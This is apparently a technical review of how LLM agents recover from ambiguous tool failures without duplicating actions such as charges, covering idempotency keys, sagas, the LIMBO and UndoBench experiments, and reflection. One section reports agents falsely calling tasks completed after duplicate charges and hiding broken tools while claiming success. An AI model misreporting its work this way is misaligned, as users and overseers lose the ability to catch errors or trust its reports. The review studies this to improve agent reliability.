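LangChain notes that a run can resume up to a week later. By then Stripe may have dropped the key and would treat a resent charge as new. A scaffold should store the time of the first attempt and, once the retention period has passed, check whether the original charge went through instead of relying on the key.

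Temporal is a durable-execution platform on which a workflow calls "Activities", the functions that do the work. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes the crash in the third row of the table above, in which the charge succeeds, the machine fails just before reporting it, and Temporal runs the Activity again. Temporal guarantees that the workflow registers exactly one completion of each Activity, but the Activity may have run several times. Temporal suggests combining the identifiers of the workflow run and the Activity into an idempotency key, because the combination stays the same across retries. The payment service still has to check the key to avoid charging twice.

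Temporal's *LangGraph integration* can run each LangGraph node as an Activity with automatic retries. If a node makes a charge without an idempotency key, these retries can also repeat the charge.

AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two ways the company's durable-execution toolkit can handle an interrupted step. By default, the toolkit runs the step again. In "at most once" mode, it confirms that it has saved a start marker before running the step, and after a crash it raises an error instead of repeating the step. AWS's example for charging a card uses this mode with retries turned off.

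This combination does not guarantee that the step runs exactly once, although AWS writes that it does. If the crash comes between the start marker and the charge, the charge never happens. The error is therefore another ambiguous result, and the scaffold needs to read back whether the charge went through. If the payment service accepts keys, the default mode with a key is better, because the toolkit can then finish the step on its own.

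According to the same page, a program that creates a random key outside a saved step will create a different one when the toolkit replays the code. Creating the key in its own step avoids this, because the replay then returns the saved key.

Idempotency keys also have to carry over when one agent delegates to another. If a main agent hands billing to a second agent, and a retry starts the second agent from scratch, the second agent will generate new keys. AWS recommends passing down the main agent's key or something derived from it, such as a hash of that key and the word "charge".

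Li argues that the Model Context Protocol, which already has an idempotency hint, should also add a standard key argument for tools that aren't idempotent. Agents mostly use keys when a tool supports them, and duplicates then become much rarer.

### Undoing an action when the service accepts no key

If the builder owns the tool, supporting keys can be as simple as adding a database column that doesn't allow the same value twice. AWS suggests `INSERT ... ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING`, which skips a second insert with the same identifier. With someone else's service, the builder can only undo the duplicate afterwards or delay the action until the agent has confirmed that it should happen.

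Undoing completed steps usually follows the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies it to groups of agents by pairing each operation with a compensating operation that reverses it, such as a refund for a charge or a cancellation for a booking. If a later step fails, the scaffold runs the compensating operations for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

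Compensation limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the customer is still charged twice before getting a refund. The scaffold also has to detect the duplicate before it can refund it, and a late commit may appear after the agent has finished. The refund can also time out, so it needs the same protection as the charge, or the customer may be refunded twice.

Some compensations will fail. Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail at a rate of 30% in 600 simulated transactions and compared Atomix's reports with the true state. Atomix classified every transaction correctly when its tracking of leftovers was on, but wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean when it was off.

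A sent email can't be undone by a compensating action, so Atomix uses a gate for irreversible actions. It runs reversible actions immediately but holds irreversible ones, returning a queued status to the agent, until the whole transaction is ready to commit. For the billing agent, the charge would run immediately and the receipt would wait until the charge was confirmed.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with other approaches in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4.1 handled 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop while tool calls failed at random. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or partly undone changes. In the second, each task was going to be abandoned but included a message to a real mail or web endpoint, and the researchers counted how many of 500 such messages were sent anyway.

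| Approach | Clean success, 10% of calls faulty | Clean success, 30% of calls faulty | Unwanted messages sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Compensate afterwards (saga) | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

All four approaches delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out, so the gate didn't block legitimate mail. The difference in clean success between Atomix and replaying is well within chance, and a larger comparison with 114 runs each also found no significant difference. The gate matters for messages because a replay can send the same email twice.

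The message counts depend on the design of the test. The researchers abandoned tasks for five reasons, 100 times each, and compensation failed every time for four of them, including timeouts and failed tools. The resulting 400 failures out of 500 don't mean that 80% of abandoned tasks in a real business would send a stray email. The researchers also built their own versions of the rival approaches, for one test harness.

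Atomix also attaches keys to actions, but the evidence on how much they help is mixed. In a synthetic test where 10% of calls arrived twice, Atomix finished cleanly every time, compared with 56% to 66% of the time for the alternatives. In the simulated shop, with the same rate of repeated deliveries, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks and the others in 53% to 73%. The second test had only 30 tasks per approach, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

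The system added about 7 microseconds per step, which is negligible compared with the time a tool call takes. The larger burden is describing each tool, which takes about 17 lines of code, and mistakes in those descriptions can make the gate fail. In 200 test runs with a wrong label for whether an action was reversible, 17 irreversible actions got past the gate. When the descriptions named too few of the records that an action touched, 66 of 200 runs ended with conflicting changes. Naming too many records was safe, since it only made agents wait for each other more.

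Holding an action also doesn't suit every task. An agent that needs a booking's confirmation number can't continue if the scaffold only tells it that the booking is queued. And when the scaffold releases a held email, the send request can time out like any other.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) handles that last moment cautiously. The system keeps outgoing actions in an outbox, each with its key and status. After a crash, unsent actions stay there. The system resends an action it had already dispatched only if it has evidence, tied to the key, that the first dispatch didn't complete. Otherwise, it sets the action aside for an audit or a compensating action. Local changes, such as edited files, are much easier to undo because Cordon makes them in a separate copy that it can discard. In tests on five failed runs, undoing local changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds, and all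 15 checks of whether work could resume afterwards passed.

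## What worked across models and scaffolds: the LIMBO experiments

The measures described so far come mostly from separate studies with different tasks and models, so they are hard to compare. Li tested many of them side by side in the LIMBO sandbox in September 2026. The study included 25,930 runs with nine models, one minimal scaffold and three production scaffolds.

### How the sandbox works

LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Each run gives the agent a task from one of twelve templates, such as charging two or three customers and emailing a summary. Li picked one write in the task and injected one of twelve faults into it:

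- The request never ran, and the agent got a timeout or a 500 server error (two faults).
- The action took effect, but the agent got a timeout (a lost acknowledgement) or a misleading 500 error (two faults).
- A batch stopped halfway.
- The request took effect late, either 90 seconds after the agent sent it or after a delay of between 40 seconds and two hours (two faults).
- The transport delivered the request twice, and the agent saw an ordinary success.
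- The agent got a clear error, for example because it had sent too many requests or a field name had changed (four faults).

The simulator writes every real effect to a ledger that the agent can't see, and Li graded the runs against this ledger. The simulated world depends only on the task, the chosen write and the fault, so all models and scaffolds faced the same situations.

The services' contracts resemble those of real services. Of the eleven kinds of write that aren't idempotent, only card charges and Mastodon posts accept an idempotency key. Some queries show a write immediately, others lag by two or three minutes, and posts to X can't be read back at all. The minimal scaffold is a plain loop with up to 40 tool calls. It lets the agent wait, ask a simulated operator for help, and list any uncertain operations in its final report.

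### Faults that a read-back can and can't settle

A read-back can show what happened after a lost acknowledgement, a misleading 500 error or a half-finished batch, but it doesn't help with late commits or redelivery. The models' results differ sharply between these two groups of faults. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate and the share of all faulted runs that ended in exactly-once success.

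| Model | Duplicates, read-back can settle it | Duplicates, late commit | Duplicates, redelivery | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
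| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

Li counts the top six as frontier models. After a lost acknowledgement they produced a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always read back before acting. After a misleading 500 the figure was 8%. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a Microsoft coding model, and GPT-5.4 mini managed only 18% and 47%. (GPT-4.1 finished just 87% of its planned runs, so Li left it out of the averages.)

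The same six frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of runs with a late commit and 74% with redelivery. The redelivery figure hardly varies between models, presumably because it depends on the tools. About a quarter of the chosen writes were idempotent or carried a key, and the rest had no protection. Late commits leave more room for judgement, and GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action clearly less often in those runs than Claude Opus 5.5 (95% intervals of 13% to 42% and 51% to 82%). Most of the other differences between models on late commits are within the margin of error.

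Agents did better on late commits when they didn't send the request again. In 99% of the 84 runs where the agent never re-sent it, the request took effect exactly once. In the 297 runs where the agent re-sent it within a minute of the timeout, 69% produced a duplicate.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these cases involved queries with delayed results, and the agents counted the delay from the error. Suppose an email request times out after 10 seconds, the email actually goes out at 90 seconds, and the sent folder lags by two minutes. The agent waits two minutes after the error and searches at 130 seconds. The email can't appear before 210 seconds, so the agent finds nothing and sends it again.

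When the request had never run, agents completed 99% of tasks and produced duplicates in 0.6% of runs. They produced no duplicates in runs without a fault, so general recklessness does not explain the results above.

Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates was due to the model, the tool contract and the type of fault. The method adds the factors to a statistical model in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. For faults that a read-back can settle, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. A builder can therefore substantially reduce duplicates from lost acknowledgements by switching to a better model, but for late commits and redelivery the tool itself has to change.

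### Recovery measures compared

Li then tested different recovery measures on four of the models, using the eight faults that matter most for recovery. Two measures changed only the prompt. One added five sentences of advice, for example that a timeout doesn't mean failure and that retries should reuse the same key. The other asked the model, after any turn with an error, to think about what had gone wrong.

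The remaining measures were code around the tools. The most elaborate, which Li calls the guard, does the following:

1. It attaches a key to a write wherever the tool accepts one.
2. Before letting an identical write through after an ambiguous error, it reads back, and reads again once the documented lag has passed.
3. If the tool isn't idempotent and has no read-back, it blocks the repeat and tells the agent to ask the operator.
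4. It adds a note to the result that the outcome is unknown.

For comparison, two reference versions had access to the simulator's true state, which no real scaffold can access. One could read only what had taken effect so far, while the other could also read pending requests.

| Measure | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Tool calls | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
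| None | 79% | 77% | 74% | 59% | 8.7 | 15,500 | 1.7 |
| Advice in the prompt | 78% | 77% | 77% | 67% | 9.3 | 18,700 | 1.6 |
| Reflection after errors | 78% | 77% | 71% | 58% | 8.4 | 15,100 | 1.5 |
| Silent retries | 51% | 51% | 51% | 48% | 6.6 | 10,800 | 0.7 |
| Retries of two clear errors only | 80% | 77% | 74% | 59% | 8.3 | 14,700 | 1.5 |
| Read-back before retry | 78% | 77% | 73% | 62% | 8.7 | 15,700 | 1.6 |
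| Guard | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% | 8.6 | 15,800 | 1.6 |
| Reference: true current state | 82% | 82% | 81% | 74% | 8.7 | 16,000 | 1.4 |
| Reference: pending requests too | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% | 8.7 | 14,500 | 1.4 |

The percentages are exactly-once success rates, and the minutes are simulated and averaged per run. Task completion was between 98% and 100% in every cell, so it doesn't separate good measures from bad ones.

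Silent retries had by far the largest effect, causing the drop from 72% to 50% described earlier. They also made the models perform almost equally, because the wrapper repeated the write before a careful model could check. Retrying only the 429 and 503 errors did no harm and saved some tokens. But in LIMBO a 503 always means the action didn't happen, and a builder would have to confirm that this holds for a real service.

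The guard raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%, level with much stronger models, while using almost no extra tokens or time. It changed little for the other three models. The average gain across all four was 4 percentage points, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The guard also cut the simulated operator's time from 0.6 to 0.4 minutes per run.

The prompt advice did surprisingly well, averaging only 1.6 points below the guard. It is also easier to add, since it is five sentences rather than a layer of code. But it used about 20% more tokens, and the weakest model scored nine points lower with the advice than with the guard. Reflection didn't help any of the four models.

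It isn't clear which part of the guard reduces duplicates. Li removed one component at a time for the two models that benefited most, and the share of runs with a duplicate stayed between 35% and 39%, compared with 36% for the full guard.

The reference versions show that there is little room for improvement on the client's side. Even a scaffold that could see every pending request averaged only 87%. Li traced 95% of its 105 remaining failures to redelivery on tools without keys, where the second copy arrives whatever the scaffold does.

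### How the guard made a strong model less careful

For GPT-6 Sol, the guard made late commits worse. The share of these runs with a duplicate rose from 50% to 71%.

The cause seems to be the guard's note that the outcome was unknown and that the guard would check before any identical retry. In late-commit runs, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator 12% of the time without the guard and 3% with it, while the rate of checking and then retrying rose from 59% to 88%. Like the model's own read-back, the guard's can't detect a pending request, so the check passed and the duplicate went out.

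The percentages are consistent with 34 runs per condition, which would make this a rise from 17 runs to 24. That is a small sample for a striking result, but a separate experiment gives it some support. In that experiment, the guard lowered the same model's exactly-once success from 77% to 72% in both the minimal scaffold and OpenAI's Codex.

Li suggests attaching keys without announcing it, or saying an outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it. For the billing agent, a safe note would be "this charge may or may not have gone through, and a search can't rule it out yet."

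### Why tools without a read-back did better

A similar pattern appears when Li groups the writes by what their tools offer. The data cover the frontier models' duplicates across all faults where the action took effect but the agent saw an error, including late commits.

| What the tool offers | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action is idempotent | 0% |
| It accepts a key | 1.5% |
| No key, but a query that is always current | 28% |
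| No key, and a query that lags | 31% |
| No key and no query | 13% |

Agents produced fewer duplicates with tools they couldn't query than with tools they could. The frontier models asked the operator in 87% of runs when they had nothing to query. When they could query, they did so in 89% to 96% of runs and accepted empty results as correct.

These results do not justify removing queries. The operator in LIMBO always answers truthfully and knows what happened, whereas a real one may have only the same outdated list as the agent. The 13% also comes from a single kind of write, posting to X. For ordinary lost acknowledgements, a query works very well if it is current. Among agents that read back before resending, 0.8% produced a duplicate with a current query and 13.4% with a lagging one.

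When a query doesn't cover pending or recent writes, the scaffold should include a note in the result saying so and naming someone who can check for them.

### A key on every write

To see what the tool contract contributes, Li changed it. In this version every write that isn't idempotent accepts a key, a half-finished batch resumes when the agent sends it again with the same key, and the tool descriptions explain the new parameter. Everything else stays the same. Overall, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4% without any guard. Broken down by fault, for the same four models:

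| Contract and measure | Lost acknowledgement | Misleading 500 | Late commit | Half-finished batch | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no guard | 9% | 21% | 61% | 25% | 74% |
| Original, guard | 0% | 0% | 68% | 0% | 74% |
| Keys everywhere, no guard | 4% | 6% | 9% | 0% | 7% |
| Keys everywhere, guard | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

With keys and the guard together, exactly-once success reached 99%. On the original tools, the guard removed all the duplicates that a read-back can prevent, but no others. Keys address duplicates caused by late commits and redelivery. Adding the guard to keys cut redelivery duplicates from 7% to zero, because the guard supplies a key when the model omits one. The remaining late-commit duplicates came from retries whose key didn't match the original request's.

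A separate benchmark, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 12 workflows in which the service carried out the action but its reply was lost. Among runs where the agent could do the task when there was no fault, 21.5% recovered with plain retries. Attaching keys raised this only to 33.2%, because just three of the 12 tools recognised them. Once the researchers made all 12 services honour keys, recovery reached 97.2%, with no duplicates. Most of the 21 remaining failures were empty or invalid replies from the model.

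When a fault interrupted a multi-step action partway through in their experiments, a separate key on each call rescued none of 315 runs. Reading back rescued 26%, all in the only one of four workflows where a query could show the intermediate state and the agent could continue from it. LIMBO's batches recovered fully because its keys let the service resume the batch. A builder shouldn't expect that from a service that only recognises a repeated request.

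#### Whether agents use the keys

Li found that agents attached a key in 98% of faulted runs once every tool accepted one. That result depends on the key being easy to identify. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key for a timed-out request and a second key that was useless for it. When the prompt labeled the second key a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions, took the useless one in 11 and left the choice unresolved in 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40.

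The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time, so this may be a weakness of smaller models. But agents' transcripts often contain identifiers from other operations, and a scaffold avoids the problem by attaching the key itself.

#### What the protocol offers

Li wants the Model Context Protocol to require a standard key argument, a status query for every write, and documented limits on how long a write can stay pending or invisible. The Model Context Protocol (2026) doesn't list an idempotency key among the changes for its July 2026 revision.

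One of the changes makes keys more important. If the stream carrying a response breaks, the client must now resend the lost request under a new request ID. If the request was a charge, the client is retrying without knowing whether the first attempt went through, and the server can't use the ID to recognise the retry. The client therefore has to send the key as an ordinary tool argument and keep it the same across retries. The revision also moves long-running tasks into an optional extension that lets a client poll a task's status. This could serve as the status query Li asks for, but only if the client receives the reply containing the task's handle.

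### Waiting instead of using keys

A retry is safe even without a key if the scaffold waits out a known limit before reading back. Li measured the effect of having the scaffold assume a limit instead. In these runs, the scaffold held back an identical retry until the assumed limit plus the documented lag had passed, then checked before sending it.

| Measure | Success, 90-second delay | Minutes per run | Success, 40 seconds to 2 hours | Minutes per run |
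|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | not tested | not tested | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys everywhere, no guard | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
| Keys everywhere, guard | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

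When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked better in practice than using keys, and it added less than a minute to the average run. So if a service documents a short limit on its delay, the builder should use that limit to set the wait.

When delays are very uneven, waiting adds too little success for the time it takes. Increasing the wait from five minutes to an hour raised the success rate by 17 percentage points but added about 44 minutes per run. The success rate was still lower than with keys, which took a minute or two. No policy based on waiting can do better than the reference version, which was given the time each pending request would land, and even that version needed 19.5 minutes per run to reach 99% success.

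The figures for uneven delays depend on the distribution Li chose and on which delays happened to be drawn. The experiment seems to have used only 34 different delays. Half of them were under five minutes, while the distribution puts about 39% there (ln(300/40) / ln(7,200/40)). With more draws, the five-minute policy would probably have looked worse and the one-hour policy slightly better. But when the delay has no limit, waiting does not work under any distribution.

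### Production scaffolds

Li repeated part of the study in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex, all connected to the same simulated services. Before the study, Li had predicted that the scaffold would explain at least 10% of the variation in duplicates. It explained 3% of the variation for faults that a read-back can settle and none of it for the others. In each of the four scaffolds, including the minimal one, between 26% and 30% of runs had a duplicate.

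Li's prediction that the guard would bring duplicates down to 2% or less in every scaffold also failed. On the original tools, duplicates stayed at 28% to 29%. When every write had a key, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of the four scaffolds, with or without the guard.

Sah and colleagues likewise found no meaningful difference between a simple tool-calling loop and LangGraph, with recovery in 25.2% and 25.8% of runs.

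The scaffold's design still matters, since silent retries, which are also part of a scaffold, lowered performance by 22 percentage points. The products Li tested happen to leave recovery mostly to the model, and Li made them more alike by restricting them to the sandbox's tools and giving them the same introduction. Their token use still differed, with a Codex run using about 153,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 in the minimal scaffold.

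### What the agents reported afterwards

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, so someone reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Most of these agents weren't hiding anything they knew, since roughly five in six of the duplicates came from late commits or redelivery. After redelivery, the transcript contains no sign of a problem. After a late commit, though, the agent has seen a timeout and could have listed the action in the final report's field for uncertain actions.

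Agents also falsely report success when they can plainly see evidence of failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents with broken tools or missing files concealed the obstacle and reported success. It also notes that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming among the misbehaviours in coding work. It is better for the scaffold to build the list of uncertain actions from its own record of timeouts and server errors, and attach it to whatever the agent writes.

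The agents weren't noticeably more careful when an action couldn't be undone. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible actions (emails and comments) without checking in 9.6% of runs, and reversible writes in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance.

### The effect of instructions and documentation

Every task in LIMBO ends with a sentence asking that each action happen exactly once. Few real users would write that, so Li removed the sentence and reran six models in the same situations.

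| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| A read-back can settle it | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

For faults that a read-back can settle, most of the change came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%. The frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. LIMBO's headline rates therefore probably understate what these models would do with ordinary instructions, and adding the sentence to a system prompt takes almost no effort.

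Tool descriptions also affect duplicates. When Li deleted the statements about how long queries lag, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in matched runs. Adding a warning to each write that it isn't idempotent didn't help (24%), and rewording the system prompt made no difference. So it's worth telling a model how long to wait before relying on a query, while a general warning seems to add nothing to its existing assumptions.

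### How far the numbers carry

The experiments used simulated services, though these follow documented conventions of real ones. They also used only twelve task templates. Runs from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so Li widened the uncertainty intervals to allow for this. For example, GPT-6 Astra's overall success rate was 79%, with an interval of 66% to 89%.

Li registered the hypotheses and analyses before the main experiment but added several important parts later: keys on every write, the waiting policies, the removed sentence, the reference version that sees pending requests, and the separate analysis of the two groups of faults. In the registered analysis, which pools all the faults, the model accounts for only 9% of the explained variation, the contract for 36% and the type of fault for 56%. The separate analysis is more useful to a builder, but it is exploratory.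 The effect of keys still seems reliable, because it is very large, it follows from how keys work, and Sah and colleagues found it independently.

Builders can also learn more from a full run than from a single decision. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 128 timeouts with weak evidence, allowing one decision for each, and it left all of them unresolved. In LIMBO, with up to 40 tool calls per run, the same model duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a model that declines to retry once may still retry a few turns later.

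The biggest uncertainty is how often each fault happens in a real service. Li's averages reflect a designed mix of faults, in which late commits and redelivery are common. Suppose that a share *s* of the timeouts after which the action takes effect are late commits, and the rest are lost acknowledgements. With the frontier models' rates, late commits cause more duplicates than lost acknowledgements when

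0.56 × *s* > 0.005 × (1 − *s*),

which is when *s* is above about 0.9%. For the two weaker models, at 18% and about 70%, the threshold is around 20%. So with a strong model, late commits are the main problem even if they are rare, and keys are where the effort should go. With a weak model on a service that seldom runs late, a read-back enforced by the scaffold may prevent more duplicates.

### Choosing a measure by fault and tool

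Unless the service documents how long a request can stay pending, the builder should assume that any request that times out may still commit later. The builder has to set up protection against redelivery before sending the first request.

| Fault | Tool accepts a key | No key, but a read-back | No key and no read-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear error, action didn't happen | Fix the cause or pause, then send again | The same | The same |
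| Lost acknowledgement | Send again with the same key | Wait out the query's lag, read back, and send again only if the action is missing | Ask someone who can see the service's own records |
| Misleading 500 error | Send again with the same key, and look the action up if the error repeats | As for a lost acknowledgement | Ask |
| Half-finished batch | Send again with the same key if the service can resume batches, otherwise read back | Read back and send only the missing items | Ask |
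| Late commit, documented limit | Send again with the same key | Wait for the limit plus the lag, then read back | Ask |
| Late commit, no known limit | Send again with the same key | Don't send again; report the outcome as unknown and ask | Don't send again; report the outcome as unknown and ask |
| Redelivery | Attach a key to the first request | Search for duplicates later and undo them where possible | Change the tool, or accept the risk |

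## Reflection steps and what the model sees after a failure

Idempotency keys and read-backs deal with requests whose outcome is unknown. They don't help when the request itself is wrong, such as when the billing agent writes the amount as "four hundred dollars" and the payment service accepts only a number. The agent then has to write a different call. Many scaffolds first ask it to reflect by writing down what went wrong and what to change.

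### When a reflection step runs

The scaffold asks the model for a reflection, the text joins the transcript, and the model's next call builds on it. The reflection contains no new facts about the outside world, since the model can draw only on the transcript and its training. The scaffold can ask for one at three points:

- *Before an action*, the model reviews the call it is about to make. This can catch a mistake before it does harm, but there is no error message to learn from yet.
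- *After an error*, the model explains the error and proposes a correction.
- *Between whole attempts*, the model looks back over a failed run and writes advice for the next one, which starts from the beginning.

A reflection also adds to the input of every later call. If the model writes a 200-token reflection and then makes ten more calls, this adds 200 output tokens and about 2,000 input tokens.

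Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, made reflection between attempts popular. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the scaffold stores and adds to the prompt for the next attempt. The method suits programming exercises and simulated games, where each attempt starts from the same state. A payment service doesn't reset between attempts, so a charge made in the first attempt remains when the second begins.

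### Wrong calls and ambiguous results

If a call fails with the error "amount must be a number", the transcript contains everything the agent needs to fix it. But the transcript doesn't show whether a call that timed out took effect, and the agent can't find that out by reflecting.

When an agent reflects on a payment error, at best it remembers to look the payment up, and at worst it concludes that the request failed and charges the customer again. In LIMBO, asking for reflection after errors helped none of the four models, three of which were frontier models.

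Reflection can also cause harm after a temporary error, such as a 429 for too many requests. The call was correct and the agent only has to wait, but a model that has just been asked what it did wrong may change the call. The scaffold should classify the response first, and prompt for a reflection only if the action definitely failed because of what the agent sent.

### Whether a recorded failure discourages a repeat

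Most scaffolds record a failed call word for word, followed by the error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that this record made them more likely to write the same call again, rather than less.

The study's main measure is the *corrective gain*, which compares the probability of the failed call before and after the scaffold records the failure:

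*G* = log *P*(failed call | transcript before the attempt) − log *P*(failed call | transcript with the call and its error).

*G* is positive if the probability falls, which is the record's intended effect, and negative if it rises. A rise from 1% to 10%, for example, gives a *G* of ln 0.01 − ln 0.10, or about −2.3 nats. The nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

A record of a failure contains both the text of the call, which a model may copy, and the information that the call failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also measured the probability after a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure:

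- The *copying effect* is the change in log-probability from the transcript before the attempt to the one with the call and the neutral reply.
- The *meaning effect* is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral reply.

The meaning effect and the copying effect add up to −*G*. Any problem caused by models misreading error messages should appear in the meaning effect, while any problem caused by models just copying text from their context should appear in the copying effect.

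Gumaan measured this in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each failed call was a correct call with one mistake deliberately added, such as a date written as "September 19, 2026" instead of "2026-09-19". The last column below gives the share of cases in which the model would have repeated the failed call word for word if it always chose the most probable next token. Before the failure, this share was zero for every model.

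| Model | Corrective gain (nats) | Copying effect | Meaning effect | Word-for-word repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 27% |

The failed call's log-probability rose by an average of 17.4 nats, or about 1.03 per token, which made each token about 2.8 times as likely on average. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but its log-probability rose by only 4.3 nats.

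The average rate of word-for-word repeats was 19%, but nearly all of them came from the three SmolLM2 models. In the other three, the failed call became much more probable but was still hardly ever the model's first choice.

The same pattern appeared when three of the models repaired short Python programs and received real error output. For at least one model, the meaning effect was slightly negative, so the error message pushed it away from the failed program. But this effect was less than 1 nat, compared with a copying effect of 71 nats.

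The effect may weaken in larger models. SmolLM2 is the only family that Gumaan tested in several sizes, and its gain shrank from −23.9 to −13.9 nats as the models grew. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. However, leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the estimate. The study tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether frontier models behave this way.

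### Changing what the transcript says

Gumaan then varied how the transcript described the failure. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, even when the new message named the argument the model should have used. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect (+0.07 nats). A repeat became 0.7 nats more likely when the error message quoted the failed call, and 3.3 nats more likely when the same call had failed twice.

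Gumaan replaced the text of the failed call with a short description generated from the scaffold's own error codes, for instance that a call to `create_event` failed because an argument was badly formatted. This made a repeat much less likely, by 13.2 nats. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, which suggests that the benefit came from removing the text of the call and not from the wording of the description.

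Gumaan tested whether this matters when an agent makes its own mistakes by having Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks with up to six steps each. The repeat rate is the share of failed actions that exactly copied an earlier failed action in the same run.

| What the scaffold does after a failure | Repeat rate | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved | Tokens written per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% | 67 |
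| Also says not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% | 47 |
| Replaces the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% | 64 |
| Deletes the failed step | 80% | 67% | 33% | 69 |
| Records everything, but blocks repeats | 8% | 12% | 42% | 69 |
| Uses a description and blocks repeats | 7% | 4% | 33% | 66 |

Deleting the failed step from the transcript gave by far the highest rate of repeated mistakes. The model always chose the most probable token, so when the scaffold restored the transcript from before a mistake, the model repeated it.

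This also explains why a clean transcript seemed so effective in the first experiment. The models wouldn't have written that experiment's failed calls on their own, so nothing would cause them to repeat the calls without the record. In the 24 tasks, by contrast, each failed call had been the model's own first choice.

To stop the model from repeating a failed call, the scaffold blocks the call's last token once the model has written everything before it. It can't block the first token instead, because the corrected call usually begins the same way. Builders can do this with a model they run themselves, but commercial APIs usually don't give them enough control over how the model picks its tokens.

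Blocking reduced repeats but did not increase the number of tasks solved. In one run, the agent tried to save a file with an invalid argument. When the repeat was blocked, it sent the same call with pieces of the error message attached as an extra argument. For a payment, a near-copy can be more dangerous than an exact repeat, because an idempotency key computed from the request's content would no longer match the original's. Blocking is also wrong after a temporary error, when the agent should retry the call unchanged.

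The instruction not to repeat failed calls was the only change that raised task success, from 10 tasks to 14, and it also reduced token use. Its effect on repeats could be due to chance. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, and with 24 tasks and one very small model, the gain may not hold elsewhere. But a builder can easily add such an instruction and test it.

### A model of contaminated retries

The poor result for deletion conflicts with Yang's advice in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) to clear the context before every retry. Yang argues that a failed attempt left in the context contaminates the next one with wrong outputs and faulty reasoning.

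The model is simple. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀. Every later attempt has a failure in its context and succeeds with a lower probability, *p*₁. The chance of success within *K* attempts follows in three steps:

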